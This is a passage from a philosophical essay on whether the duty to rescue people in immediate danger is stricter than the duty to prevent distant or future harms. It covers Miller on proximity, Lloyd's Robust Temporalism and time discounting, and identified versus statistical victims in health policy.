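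Unger also describes what he calls futility thinking. Poverty is so vast that a gift seems to change nothing, whereas the driver who takes the wounded man to a hospital seems to have set everything right. Hartford points out that this is also an illusion, because the driver has only solved the nearest problem and has no more rid the world of dire need than the donor has.

If Unger is right, much of the difference people feel between rescue and prevention is an artefact of how conspicuous the victims are, because nobody is less conspicuous than a victim whose danger has not yet begun. Hartford tries to save part of the common reaction by separating whether an act is wrong from how much the agent is to blame. An excuse can reduce blame without making the act right. Cult members who are manipulated into believing they must poison their children do wrong if they do so, but others may blame them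 less. On quality of will accounts, blame depends on how much concern for other people an act reveals. Walking past a bleeding man reveals gross indifference, while deleting an email may reveal only distraction. Distance can therefore affect blame even if it does not affect what morality permits.

Her proposal fits the Göttingen finding well, because the more directly a victim's suffering strikes people, the more callous they must be to ignore it. It also gives a plausible account of prevention. An official who neglects a flood barrier seems less monstrous than a man who watches a child drown, although the official's neglect may be just as wrong and may kill more people. But the proposal would not satisfy those who think the child at the pond has a stronger claim to help, because their view is about duty.

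### A right to rescue

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller defends a special duty towards people in danger whom one directly encounters. He agrees with Singer that physical distance has no moral significance in itself, but asks whether being close to someone creates a morally significant relationship.

Miller classes the duty to rescue as a duty of justice, meaning that the victim has a right to be rescued and that other people may enforce the duty. Suppose a bather is struggling in the sea while a strong swimmer looks on complacently, and you cannot swim. He thinks you may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the water and, if the threat fails, even unscrew the lens and throw it in to show that you are serious. Few people would think it permissible to do the same to somebody who ignores an appeal for famine relief.

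Miller argues that a general duty to prevent harm cannot explain such a duty. He imagines a man hurrying to catch the weekly plane to a famine relief operation that will stall without him. If the man must stop for a drowning child even though he will miss the plane, his duty cannot be simply to avert as much harm as possible. Miller adds that people still believe he must stop when going on would certainly save more lives. Miller's position is less secure than he suggests, since Bauhn, who also defends a strict duty of rescue, concedes that you should save ten people rather than the child when nobody else can save the ten.

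In Miller's other example, rescue conflicts with prevention. Pol Pot is sinking in quicksand, and if he survives he will go on harming people. Miller thinks you must pull him out unless he is an immediate threat to those around him, in which case leaving him there is like killing in self-defence. On this view, the harm he will do later does not release you from the duty to rescue him. Many readers will agree, but the case is a poor test of how much future victims matter, because their deaths depend on Pol Pot's later choices and people could arrest him once he is out. If letting him sink were the only way to stop him, the verdict would be much less obvious.

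This account also answers Hope's doubt that the men stranded on rocks had any right to rescue. Miller, building on a point of Elizabeth Anscombe's, holds that each victim has the right, but that it creates an obligation only for someone who can carry out the rescue. You may save two of the men even though this leaves you unable to save the third. If you had handcuffed yourself to a tree to avoid the trouble, you would also be unable to save him, but you would have no excuse.

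Miller rejects two other explanations of the duty. Some writers treat it as part of a bargain by which citizens protect one another, but he thinks a traveller must accept the same risks for a stranger abroad as for a fellow citizen at home. Scanlon's Rescue Principle holds that it is wrong to refuse a slight or even moderate sacrifice that would prevent something very bad. Miller objects that this covers all preventable harms, and so does not explain what is distinctive about directly encountering someone in imminent danger. This objection has force only if such encounters are distinctive, which Miller has to show.

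### Sole ability, encounter and personal space

Somebody should act partly because the victim is in danger and helping requires little sacrifice, but this does not explain why the duty falls on a particular person who happens to be passing. Lord Reid, a British judge, thought that "mere accidental propinquity" could not create a legal duty, though he accepted that there might be a moral one. Miller offers three explanations of why closeness matters and thinks they can work together if none is sufficient alone.

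One factor connected with nearness is unique vulnerability. To save somebody in immediate danger, a rescuer must learn of the danger and act fast, and usually only a person close by can do both. The victim then depends entirely on that person's decision, whereas a famine victim does not depend on any one donor. Miller admits that a distant person may sometimes be the only one able to help. A drone operator might see someone in peril through a remote camera and be able to save him by steering the drone, which might be the only one in the area. Miller says that if the operator has a duty to rescue, we must either revise our idea of closeness or accept that the duty sometimes holds at a distance. He adds that we might interpret the duty more broadly if such cases became common.

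It is hard to see why they would have to become common first, since if the hundredth operator must steer his drone to the victim, so must the first. Miller is also wary of Kamm's example of people whose arms can reach across India, because he thinks such powers would transform our whole understanding of moral agency. That caution is reasonable for such arms, but remote cameras and drones already exist. The engineer's case needs no technology beyond a valve, and the wardens depend on her decision as completely as the drowning child depends on the passer-by. Unique vulnerability is therefore a good reason for a strict duty, but some people who are far away and some who are not yet in danger are uniquely vulnerable too.

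Miller's second explanation of why proximity matters is personal encounter. The rescuer recognises someone who needs help, the victim sees someone who could give it, and they may exchange words or looks. After that, Miller says, it would be appalling to walk away because helping was inconvenient. As he notes, Jeremy Waldron and Soran Reader also explain proximity's importance this way, while Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), treats proximity and encounter as independent grounds of the duty to rescue.

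Cases that involve only nearness or only an encounter favour Woollard over anyone who makes encounter essential. Suppose a passer-by finds a man lying unconscious in a stream. They exchange no words or looks, but her duty to lift his head out of the water is just as strict. Now suppose that a man trapped in a flooding cellar dials a wrong number and reaches a stranger in another country, who could alert his local fire brigade. Miller doubts that remote meetings have quite the same significance as meetings in person, but the stranger plainly must make the call. However, in both cases only one person can help, which may explain the duty without either nearness or encounter. The duty also seems strict in the cases of Pummer's button and the engineer's valve, which involve sole ability to help without nearness or encounter.

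Direct contact with a victim may still make refusing to help worse. Hanging up on a man who is begging for help insults him as well as leaving him to die. Miller mentions a similar extra wrong in discussing Anscombe. A rescuer who can save only one of two people and chooses the white victim because of race does not violate the black victim's right to be saved, but he does disrespect her. In the same way, refusing someone face to face could be worse than failing a person one has never met, even if both had an equal right to help. This would also explain why directness affects people's ratings in the experiments, though we cannot tell from those findings whether people are noticing a real wrong or just reacting to a vivid case.

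Miller's third explanation is personal space, the area around our bodies over which we claim a kind of sovereignty. This claim is why we object when somebody stands too close, and partly why people want private property. Miller argues that those who make it should accept some responsibility for what happens in that area. They should not leave hazards there for people who might innocently enter, and by extension they should rescue anyone who comes to harm there. Kamm also treats responsibility as the counterpart of a special claim, in her case the claim to put one's own interests first. Miller accepts that people may do this but is not convinced that it explains why they should care more about what happens close to them.

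Personal space normally extends only a few paces, but a lone witness may have to save a swimmer a hundred yards out. Miller answers that the space can stretch. Someone being followed by a stalker may demand that he leave the whole area in which she can see him, even if he never comes close. Miller suggests that the urgency of a rescue can also stretch the space. But if the space expands to include whoever urgently needs help, the need determines how far the duty extends, and the space adds little. The argument also supports more than rescue, because Miller derives the duty of rescue from a duty not to leave hazards lying about, which he takes to be more obvious. That is a duty of prevention, since it protects people who are not yet in peril.

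Nearness might matter as a tie-breaker. We can imagine a third version of Kamm's story in which the traveller sees one child drowning in the pond beside her and knows of another drowning far away. Her $500 will work either machine but not both, and nobody else can help either child. Many people would save the near child, and it would be strange to blame them. But she would not seem to wrong that child by saving the other, and if her money could save two distant children, nearness would seem a weak reason to let both die. Anyone who disagrees gives nearness weight in itself. For everyone else, the pond case seems compelling mainly because the passer-by is the only person who can save the child and can do so with little sacrifice.

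### How much nearness limits the demands

Miller gives another argument for keeping closeness in the account. Being able to prevent severe harm with modest sacrifice always gives a person some reason to act, but if it always created an enforceable duty, it could severely limit her freedom, because in principle very many people might need her help. Few of us are often physically close to someone who needs rescuing, so restricting the normal duty to such cases keeps it light. It also spreads the duty widely, since anyone might need rescuing or, on rare occasions, have to rescue someone. Miller hopes this will reassure libertarians and Kantians, who tend to distrust positive duties that people have not taken on by contract. He says lifeguards and other professionals should carry out rescues where rescues are frequent.

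A person may also arrange her life so that she rarely meets anyone in danger. Miller calls somebody who deliberately avoids such situations "something of a moral louse", but thinks he breaches no duty to the people he might have saved. However, nobody may come upon a victim and then walk away until she can no longer hear him. Once closeness has created a duty to rescue, it lasts until she fulfils it or circumstances change, for instance because a better rescuer arrives.

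Limiting demands is a legitimate aim, but closeness is a crude way to achieve it. The restriction would excuse a drone operator who could save one life, once, by moving a joystick, although that demands almost nothing of him. Yet it would require someone who lives beside a treacherous beach with no lifeguard to swim out every week. A limit on the total that a person must sacrifice for others would require the operator to act and allow the beach-dweller some rest, and it would apply equally to prevention. Miller could reply that a rule about closeness is easier to follow than a running total, and that people may enforce a right only when everyone can tell who must respect it. This is a good reason to have a simple public rule for ordinary emergencies, but it does not show that people in exceptional cases like the drone operator's or the engineer's have only an optional reason to help.

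### When the danger threatens the helper too

In the cases so far, one person is in danger and another is safe. Suppose instead that astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in twenty years and kill everyone. Whether or not the delay matters, distance gives nobody an excuse for not helping. Every potential helper is also a potential victim and lives among others, and deflecting the asteroid would save the child next door as well as strangers abroad. So even someone who thinks people have duties only to those near them has grounds to support the effort.

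The permission to favour one's own interests, which ordinarily lets a person hold back because helping would take something from her own life, also has less justification here. Her own life is among those at stake, so money spent on a successful defence is less of a sacrifice than the same sum spent on strangers alone. But one taxpayer's contribution will hardly affect whether the defence succeeds, so she may still be better off letting others pay. On Hartford's view, danger to the agent might also make her less blameworthy for doing nothing. A person who ignores a threat to herself and her family may have failed to take it seriously, which is different from not caring whether strangers die, though her failure might be just as wrong.

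In such a case, people's duties differ according to what they are able to do. An ordinary resident of the threatened planet has no unique power over anyone's survival, and her duty depends on how many people should share a task that none can do alone. But a few people may be able to do something indispensable. If only one astronomer has seen the asteroid, and nobody else will look at that part of the sky until it is too late to act, then everyone's survival depends on whether she reports it. She has met almost none of these people, and most live thousands of miles away. Reporting it would take her an afternoon, and her duty to do so is as strict as the passer-by's duty to save the child.

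## Imminence and distance in time

An astronomer who alone has seen an asteroid heading for Earth must report it now, even if it will not arrive for twenty years. This is a problem for the view that a passer-by must save a child drowning in a pond because the child will die within minutes. A harm is imminent if it will strike very soon unless someone acts. The child's death is imminent, but it is also almost certain without help, the passer-by will have no later chance to prevent it, and nobody else has time to act. Someone who calls the rescue urgent could mean any of these. To find out which of them the duty depends on, we need a case in which the harm is far off but the chance to prevent it is close at hand.

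### A dam that will fail in ten years

An earth dam stands above a village of two hundred people. A crack deep in its inner face will make it burst in ten years, killing everyone in the village. The reservoir is empty this month for the first time in decades, and once it refills nobody will be able to reach the crack. Ines, a builder working on a nearby farm, finds it. She has the materials and could seal it in a day. The dam's owner thinks she is a crank, and the villagers will not leave their homes on a stranger's word.

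Ines must seal the crack even though the deaths she would prevent are ten years away, just as the engineer must close the valve. Changing one detail of her case at a time shows what her duty depends on.

Suppose the owner empties the reservoir every summer. Ines may then finish her job on the farm and come back next year, as long as she makes sure that somebody seals the crack in time. She has the same duty but some choice about when to fulfil it. A last chance removes that choice, but it cannot create the duty. People often pass up a last chance, such as the last chance to buy a cheap ticket, without doing anything wrong. Ines's last chance matters only because two hundred people will die if nobody seals the crack.

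A harm can also be imminent when the last chance to prevent it is still some time away. A walker learns at noon that a river will flood a campsite at midnight, and she will pass the campsite at six on her way home. She must warn the campers, but she does not have to run there at noon. The passer-by at the pond must act at once because she has no time to spare.

If the dam had only one chance in ten thousand of bursting, Ines would have much less reason to give up a day, since her work would prevent a fiftieth of a death on average. But the duty does not require near-certainty. If the child had an even chance of scrambling out alone, the passer-by would still have to wade in. The more likely the harm, the more a person must sacrifice to prevent it, and people forecast the next minute far better than the next decade. No real engineer could name the year in which a dam will burst. This uncertainty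 explains much of why distant harms seem less pressing, even if timing itself has no moral weight.

Finally, suppose that the owner believes Ines after all and books a repair crew for Friday. She can go home because the crew will do the work. She could not go home merely because a crew had time to come, just as the passer-by at the pond cannot leave merely because idle onlookers could wade in. Ten years normally give other people many chances to act. An inspector may find the crack, a new owner may listen, or the villagers may move away. The story had to rule out all of these to put Ines in the passer-by's position. Because such chances usually remain in real life, it is often reasonable to be relaxed about distant harms until those chances have gone.

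The duty therefore depends on what the victims stand to lose, how likely they are to lose it and whether anyone else will prevent it. When Ines must act depends on when her last chance to prevent the loss comes. Imminence is usually good evidence about all of these, but it has no further role in the dam case.

### A test of the date alone

A defender of imminence could reply that Ines's duty, though strict, would be even stronger if the dam were going to burst tonight. A choice between two groups tests this better. Imagine two remote monasteries whose monks never leave, each with a faulty boiler. Ines can repair only one boiler, and only today. Without a repair, the first will explode next week and kill a hundred monks, all aged thirty. The second will explode in ten years and kill a hundred monks who are now twenty. Everyone who dies will die at thirty. If all the monks were twenty today,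 those in the first monastery would lose ten more years of life than those in the second, which would be a reason to save them apart from imminence.

It is hard to see how the older monks could show that they have the stronger claim, since each monk in either monastery stands to lose everything after the age of thirty. If the second monastery had one more monk, it would be hard to blame Ines for choosing it. Some readers will still feel that she must save the older monks, even after setting aside every doubt about what might happen in ten years, because they think nearness in time matters in itself.

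### Lloyd's Robust Temporalism

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends this view under the name Robust Temporalism, on which nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. Lloyd measures the time from the choice to the harm, so the deaths that Ines could prevent are ten years away even though she must act this month. He also thinks that morality sometimes requires, rather than merely permits, saving a smaller group whose danger is nearer. By his own account, almost every philosopher who has written on the subject disagrees. The essay won the 2021 Essay Prize for global priorities research, but in June 2026 his publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, still showed it only as a working paper.

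In Lloyd's main case, Bunker, a woman will spend the rest of her life inside a military bunker that houses two missiles. One will fire in five days and kill all 5,000 inhabitants of Town One. The other will fire in seventy years and kill all 6,000 people who will then live in Town Two. She can deactivate only one. Lloyd reports that many people he has discussed the case with think she should save Town One.

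He gives no count, and the numbers are too close for the case to prove much. If the strength of the duty grows in proportion to the number of people saved, she should save Town One only if a life seventy years away counts for less than five-sixths of a life now. But someone might also suspect that the missile will rust, that the inhabitants will have moved, or that somebody will find another way to disarm it. If she puts the chance of this above one in six, she will expect fewer than 5,000 deaths in Town Two, and can choose Town One even if she gives no weight to when the deaths occur. Lloyd's story rules out such doubts, but people do not always set them aside. Bunker would be a better test if Town Two had 60,000 inhabitants.

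### What Frederick's survey found

Both sides cite a survey that Shane Frederick published in 2003. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, 64% called them equally bad. In another question, 80% preferred saving 100 lives in this generation and in each of the next two to saving 300 in this generation and none in the next two. The political philosopher Simon Caney concludes that people are less inclined to discount the future than others assume.

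Lloyd replies that "equally bad" describes outcomes, while Robust Temporalism is about duties, and that the 80% may have cared about equality between generations. He notes that when Frederick asked in the same survey how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324. In another question, 54% preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in twenty-five years to saving 55 now and 105 in twenty-five years, although the second programme would save ten more people and spread the lives saved more evenly over time.

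These two answers are fairly consistent, since an answer of 324 amounts to discounting lives by a little under 1.2% a year, and anyone who discounts by more than about 0.8% a year would make the majority's choice in the other question. But Frederick doubted that such results were robust. Asking how many future lives equal 100 present ones suggests an answer above 100, and respondents may have wondered whether the promised lives would really be saved. Lloyd reports these doubts and warns against drawing firm conclusions from one study, but thinks the survey supports his side on balance. His distinction between outcomes and duties weakens that claim, because people who call two programmes equally good may also be comparing outcomes, and the survey mainly shows that people's answers depend on the question.

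### Is the feeling a failure of imagination?

Many economists and philosophers have thought that people care less about the future because they imagine it poorly. Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", and the mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting future wellbeing "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Psychologists have since found that people often imagine a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same one in the present, and tend to think of their future selves almost as other people.

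Lloyd accepts that this may explain why people neglect their own futures, but doubts that it explains Bunker. Everyone in the two towns is a stranger, and 5,000 strangers now are no easier to picture than 6,000 strangers later, especially if the story adds that life will hardly change in seventy years. He also cites two studies of attitudes to public policy. One found that the people who were least patient about their own affairs were, if anything, more patient about policy, and the other found no connection between the two.

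This is a good reply to Pigou, but it does not remove the doubts about whether the second missile will ever kill anyone, and those doubts would lead even a person with a perfect imagination to choose Town One. Ramsey may not have fully believed his own remark. Beard and Kaczmarek note in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that he elsewhere described his picture of the world as drawn in perspective, in time as well as in space, with human beings in the foreground.

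### Contemporaries as a kind of company

An intuition about missiles does not explain why time would matter, so Lloyd looks for an explanation in special obligations. Most people think their relationships with family, friends and fellow citizens mean they owe these people more than they owe strangers. Lloyd argues that people who are close in time are also related in a way that matters.

Lloyd defines a person's region of moral concern as the set of all events she can still influence. Nobody can affect the past, so nobody today can have a duty to prevent the Second World War. Because nothing can have effects faster than light, the region is what physicists call the person's future light cone, which starts where she is now and widens over time. The woman in the bunker has almost the same region as the people of Town One will have in five days' time, so both may have to worry about the next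 seventy years. When the second missile reaches the people of Town Two, they will be unable to affect those years. Lloyd says the woman therefore shares a moral burden with Town One that she does not share with Town Two. He thinks it plausible that this strengthens her duty to save Town One, and he thinks critics must now show why it does not.

The relation is much thinner than friendship. Friends know and rely on each other, while two people with the same region of moral concern may never affect the same event or learn of each other's existence. Lloyd also admits that he cannot yet define how much two regions overlap, because the future may have no end. Even if the future does end, say in a billion years, losing the first seventy years would barely reduce what both groups could influence, and the discount would be nowhere near the one-sixth that Bunker needs.

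Lloyd notes that a being that cannot have duties has no region of moral concern, so on his argument nearness in time cannot strengthen anyone's duty to it. He concludes that the argument fits naturally with the view that moral agents have a higher moral status than other beings. But small children are not yet moral agents. If the child in the pond is two years old, Lloyd's argument gives the passer-by no more reason to save it today than she would have to save a two-year-old in seventy years. The argument would strengthen her duty to a drowning adult, but defenders of the pond case had the child in mind.

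The argument does better against a comparison with space. Gregory Kavka objected that a person's location in space does not affect how much she deserves help, and asked why her location in time should. One could reply that distance in space matters too, as Kamm believes, but Lloyd does not need this reply. Suppose two people in different places will die at the same moment without your help, and you can save only one. You can reach either of them, so you can now influence everything that either could influence after that moment. The overlap between your region of influence and each victim's is therefore the whole of the victim's region, and the two victims' regions have the same size and shape. So nearness in space adds nothing to the duty to save lives.

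Lloyd calls a duty spooky if it concerns events that affect people without physically reaching them, such as the destruction of an artist's work after her death. Distance in space could matter only to these duties, and even then very little. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, so by Lloyd's measure someone on the moon now is closer to you than your neighbour will be in four seconds.

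### Why the discount has to stop

If a duty is stronger when the danger is nearer in time, we also need to know how quickly it weakens as the danger gets further away in time. The simplest assumption is a constant rate, so that the duty to save someone who will die in t years is δ^t times as strong as the duty to save someone who will die now, where δ is slightly less than 1. Only this kind of discounting is time-consistent, meaning that if it is right to prefer one group to another now, it will still be right next year, when both dangers are a year closer.

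But a constant rate leads to absurd results, because δ^t shrinks towards zero. One life today would outweigh a billion lives about 680 years from now at a rate of 3% a year, or roughly 2,060 years from now at 1%. Lloyd thinks that no distance in time could justify such a choice, and he concludes that the discount factor must level off above zero. His comparison with special obligations supports this. People already have a general duty to save lives, which friendship or shared citizenship can strengthen. Nearness in time also strengthens this duty, and the general duty remains when that added strength has faded.

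Such a floor makes the duty time-inconsistent. Suppose the floor is a quarter of the duty's full strength and the part above the floor halves with every twenty years of distance. You can save ten people in 100 years' time or fifteen people in 120 years' time. Today the ten count for about 2.7 and the fifteen for about 3.9, so you should plan to save the fifteen. In 100 years, the ten will count for 10 and the fifteen for about 9.4, so you should then save the ten instead. Since you can foresee this, you have some reason to commit yourself now to saving the fifteen, even if you are sure you will always do what you ought to do.

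Lloyd tries to make this less strange with a story about a perfectly good man who sets up a charitable foundation to support a museum of his archaeologist wife's discoveries. An oracle tells him that she will die in some decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He has some reason to give the foundation a charter he cannot change, although he knows that he will later have strong reasons to spend the money on cancer research. The story shows that a good person's duties can change in ways he foresees and may want to guard against. But his duties change because his wife dies and he remarries. In the case of the ten and the fifteen, only a hundred years pass, and whether the passage of time alone can change a duty is the point in dispute.

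Much depends on how low the floor is, which Lloyd's argument does not settle. He considers a donor who can spend $3,500 either to save one life from malaria soon or, on a very favourable estimate, to add 500 lives to the expected future by making human extinction from biotechnology less likely. Most of those 500 people would live in the extremely distant future, so the donor should save the life from malaria if the floor is clearly below one five-hundredth. Lloyd thinks it may well be that low. If the floor were one-tenth, the donor should reduce the extinction risk instead.

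For harms that people now alive may suffer, the floor hardly matters. At the rate implied by the median answer to Frederick's question, a death in ten years counts for almost nine-tenths of a death today, and a death in twenty years for about four-fifths. Ines's two hundred villagers would count as much as 178 people in immediate danger, so she would still have to give up her day. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI catastrophe if one came that soon.

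### The case from impartiality

Caney argues that nobody should lose out because of a personal property that has no moral importance. That is why it is wrong to discriminate by race, gender or class, and he thinks a person's date of birth is just as arbitrary. We may favour people who are needier or more deserving, but "simply being born further into the future" makes nobody less needy or less deserving.

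This argument works against anyone who thinks that later people matter less, but Lloyd does not claim that. A mother who saves her own child before a stranger's acts on her relation to her child, not on a belief that the stranger's child is worth less. Lloyd likewise says that nearness in time relates the agent to the victim, and the people of Town Two will owe more to their own contemporaries. So impartiality alone does not refute him. But Caney is writing about political decisions, and a minister who must choose which of two dams to repair may not favour the one above her sister's house. She may perhaps favour her fellow citizens, because it is her job to protect them. For Lloyd's view to guide her, nearness in time would have to be more like citizenship than kinship, and it lacks the institutions and mutual obligations that make citizenship matter.

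Derek Parfit argued against discounting the interests of future people by identifying the considerations that distance in time stands in for. Beard and Kaczmarek report two of his arguments from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some people say that we may give future people less weight because they will be richer. Parfit replied that some of them will not be, and that it is wrong to give those people less weight because others born at the same time are doing well. Others point out that there may be no future people, because humanity may die out first. Parfit thought that this risk belongs in the estimate of what an act is likely to achieve, and gives no reason to care less about the people it would help. In both cases, once we account for the underlying consideration directly, distance in time gives no further reason to discount.

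### Kinship, community and other things that time tracks

Several philosophers who defend some discounting agree with Parfit that distance in time matters only because other things change with it. Andreas Mogensen thinks that humanity as a whole may care more about the next generation than about later ones, because the next generation are its children. Beard and Kaczmarek quote him as saying that what matters in the end "is not distance in time, but in the family tree". Avner de-Shalit gives priority to members of our own moral community, which changes over the centuries. Duncan Purves observes that people further in the future are more likely to owe their existence to the policy that burdens them. He thinks that those whose lives are worth living then have some reason to be glad of the policy.

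Lloyd's view differs from these because it allows no exceptions. Suppose a woman's daughter enters suspended animation, and a fault in the machine will kill her in seventy years. On Mogensen's view, the daughter is as close to her mother as ever, because their places in the family tree have not changed. Lloyd's view implies that the mother's duty to save her is somewhat weaker than it would be if the machine were going to fail in a few days. Few parents would accept that, although they might well make the more urgent repair first.

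None of these theories gives Ines an excuse. Nearly all the villagers who will die in ten years are alive today, sealing a crack has little effect on who will be born, and the village belongs to the same community now as it will then. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues against discounting on the grounds that generations overlap. Many of today's children will still be alive in 2100, so discounting by date gives less weight to some people who already exist, and no line separates present from future generations.

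The theories are more relevant to Bunker, since most of the people in Town Two are not yet born. But some of the usual discounts are too small to settle the case. The economist Nicholas Stern discounts future wellbeing by 0.1% a year for the risk that humanity dies out. Over seventy years that reduces the 6,000 people in Town Two to the equivalent of about 5,600, which is still more than Town One. Expected growth in wealth does not justify discounting these deaths either, because being richer does not make dying less bad. Beard and Kaczmarek argue more plausibly that richer people in the future may be able to deal with future poverty more easily than anyone can now, so it may be unfair to ask present people to deal with it as well. That is a reason to leave a problem to others who can and will solve it, so it does not apply to Ines or to the woman in the bunker.

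Experiments suggest that people treat closeness in time rather like closeness of other kinds. In *Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism*, Schubert, Caviola, Savulescu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to choose between a charity for their compatriots and one for whoever in the world needed help most. The further in the future the beneficiaries would live, the more people chose the global charity. The effect was smaller but persisted when the researchers told participants to assume that the United States would still exist. Preference for one's local community and family weakened with distance in time in the same way. People who favoured their compatriots also tended to favour present people over future ones.

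Lloyd could welcome that last result, because it suggests that people regard their contemporaries as a group to which they have special ties. Caney could welcome it too, because the researchers compare it with findings that other forms of partiality, such as racism and speciesism, tend to go together, and some of those are plainly prejudices. Whether favouring one's contemporaries is more like loyalty or prejudice depends on whether the relation has any value, which psychology cannot settle.

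### Imminence in the law

The law gives imminence a more definite role. Most legal systems allow force in self-defence only against an attack that is under way or about to begin, and accept a plea of necessity for breaking the law only if the danger was present or close. Duties to help strangers have similar limits. According to Freeman, in *Criminal Liability and the Duty to Aid the Distressed*, Anglo-American common law imposes no general duty to help, while continental systems punish people who fail to do so. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code covers accidents, emergencies and common danger, such as a fire or flood that threatens the public. Vermont departs from the common law by requiring reasonable help for someone in danger of grave physical harm, if the helper runs no risk. Neither law seems to cover Ines's case, since no water is rising and nobody in the village is in danger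 today.

There are good legal reasons for such limits. A criminal law must let people know in advance when they have to act, and Freeman lists vagueness among the usual objections to a legal duty to rescue. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, notes that requiring an emergency sets the proposed duty apart from ordinary duties of care, which can arise in routine situations and be very burdensome. A right to kill in self-defence based on a forecast would lead to many mistaken killings, often when the police still had time to act. These reasons explain why courts want a rule that they can apply and people cannot easily abuse, but they do not show that Ines, who knows what will happen, may go home. Nor does the law always wait for an emergency. Weinrib cites an English case of 1855 in which a traveller was injured at night when his carriage passed an unlit hole that the defendant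 had dug in a highway. The court treated the digging and the failure to light the hole as one complex act. Anyone who digs such a hole ought to light it before a carriage comes near. Thomas Macaulay said in his notes on a penal code for India that a man whose job was to warn travellers about a swollen river would commit murder if he knowingly let one try to ford it. Macaulay would not have punished a stranger who kept silent in the same way. Freeman finds this distinction unconvincing, and few people would think better of the stranger because the traveller had not yet stepped into the water.

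## Known victims and unknown victims

An identified victim is a particular person whom somebody knows to be in danger, such as the traveller Macaulay's stranger fails to warn at the river. A statistical victim is one of a group in which some members will come to harm, though nobody knows which, such as whoever falls into a hole that a man leaves unlit in a highway. Rescue usually saves identified victims and prevention usually saves statistical ones, so if people owe more to identified victims, that may make the duty to rescue stricter than the duty to prevent.

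The contrast, however, combines three differences: whether the helper knows who is in danger, whether she cares about that person in particular, and whether the danger falls entirely on one person or is spread thinly over many. Suppose the engineer at the gas plant finds two open valves and can close only one before the contractor arrives. Each valve, if left open, will kill the lone warden of a different mountain refuge next autumn. A list on the wall names one warden, Marta, and the other's name is in a sealed envelope on the desk. If knowing who is in danger mattered in itself, the engineer would have a reason to favour Marta that she could remove by opening the envelope. That is hard to believe, since reading someone's name does not make his life more worth saving.

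If the engineer sees a photograph of Marta with her two children, she may feel for her and close Marta's valve. She would then be acting out of concern, and we can ask whether that is a good reason. At a third refuge, fifty wardens will draw lots in September for the autumn shift, so each has one chance in fifty of dying if the valve there stays open. It is a different question whether people have weaker claims when a danger is spread among them like this. Norman Daniels argues in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) that they do.

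### From Schelling's essay to the rule of rescue

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the contrast between known and unknown victims in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018) quotes its best-known passage. Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, people will flood the post office with small donations. If they learn that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and slightly more patients will die, few will give money. Daniels mentions a real case of such generosity, that of Jessica McClure, who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. But Schelling's two cases also differ in ways other than whether the victim is known. The girl is a child, she will die soon,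 and people choose to give to her, whereas a tax is compulsory.

In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for this pull towards known victims. *The rule of rescue* (2003), by John McKie and Jeff Richardson, separates several components. The rule conflicts with cost-effectiveness analysis, favours identifiable lives over statistical ones, and involves a reaction of shock and horror. It also favours lifesaving treatment over other treatment, although people sometimes extend it to conditions that do not threaten life. McKie and Richardson ask whether duty or sympathy drives the rule. Only one component concerns who the victims are, so evidence that people follow the rule is not necessarily evidence that they care about identity.

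Favoring known victims can mean giving up much larger health benefits for unknown ones. Health economists measure these benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equivalent. Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, cites an estimate that a budget that buys 10 QALYs from dialysis would buy 1,197 from anti-smoking campaigns. Yet he writes that everyone who needs dialysis gets it, while the campaigns could reach more people with more money. Further campaigns may achieve less, because the smokers who most want to quit tend to quit first. But even if the estimate overstated the campaigns' benefit tenfold, they would still produce about twelve times as much health as dialysis for the same money.

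The estimate is hard to interpret because it counts years rather than people. A budget of that size might give either one dialysis patient ten more years or about 600 smokers two more years each. Someone may favour the patient because he stands to lose more than any one smoker, and would take the same view if nobody knew his name.

Health policy in Oregon shows how easily a victim's identity is confused with other factors. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Television covered the case widely, and Rulli and Millum report that the outrage helped prompt reform of the state's health plan. The legislature eventually chose to cover more people rather than pay for expensive procedures for a few.

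Oregon then drew up a list that ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. According to an analysis by David Hadorn that Sinclair quotes, the list placed surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy just below dental caps and splints for a jaw disorder. Hadorn concluded that people cannot stand by when an identified person's life is visibly in danger. That explanation fits Coby Howard's case but not the list, which ranked treatments for future patients whom nobody could name. People still found it absurd to rank appendicitis below a damaged tooth, probably because a patient with appendicitis stands to lose so much more.

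Britain has a similar rule. In 2005 the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, questioned local officials' refusal to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin for a patient, and they reversed it. In 2009, after more such disputes, NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, relaxed its cost limit for life-extending treatments for patients who would otherwise live less than two years. The protests were often about particular patients, but the rule covers anyone with a short life expectancy.

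### What the experiments show

Psychologists call the tendency to give more to identified victims the identifiable victim effect. Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein tested explanations for it in 1997. According to Sinclair, their subjects cared more about saving lives when the people in danger made up a large part of the group the researchers assigned them to. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that this was the main cause of the effect, since an identified victim is a group of one, and the whole group will die without help. If they were right, people respond mostly to how risk is spread and much less to knowing who is at risk.

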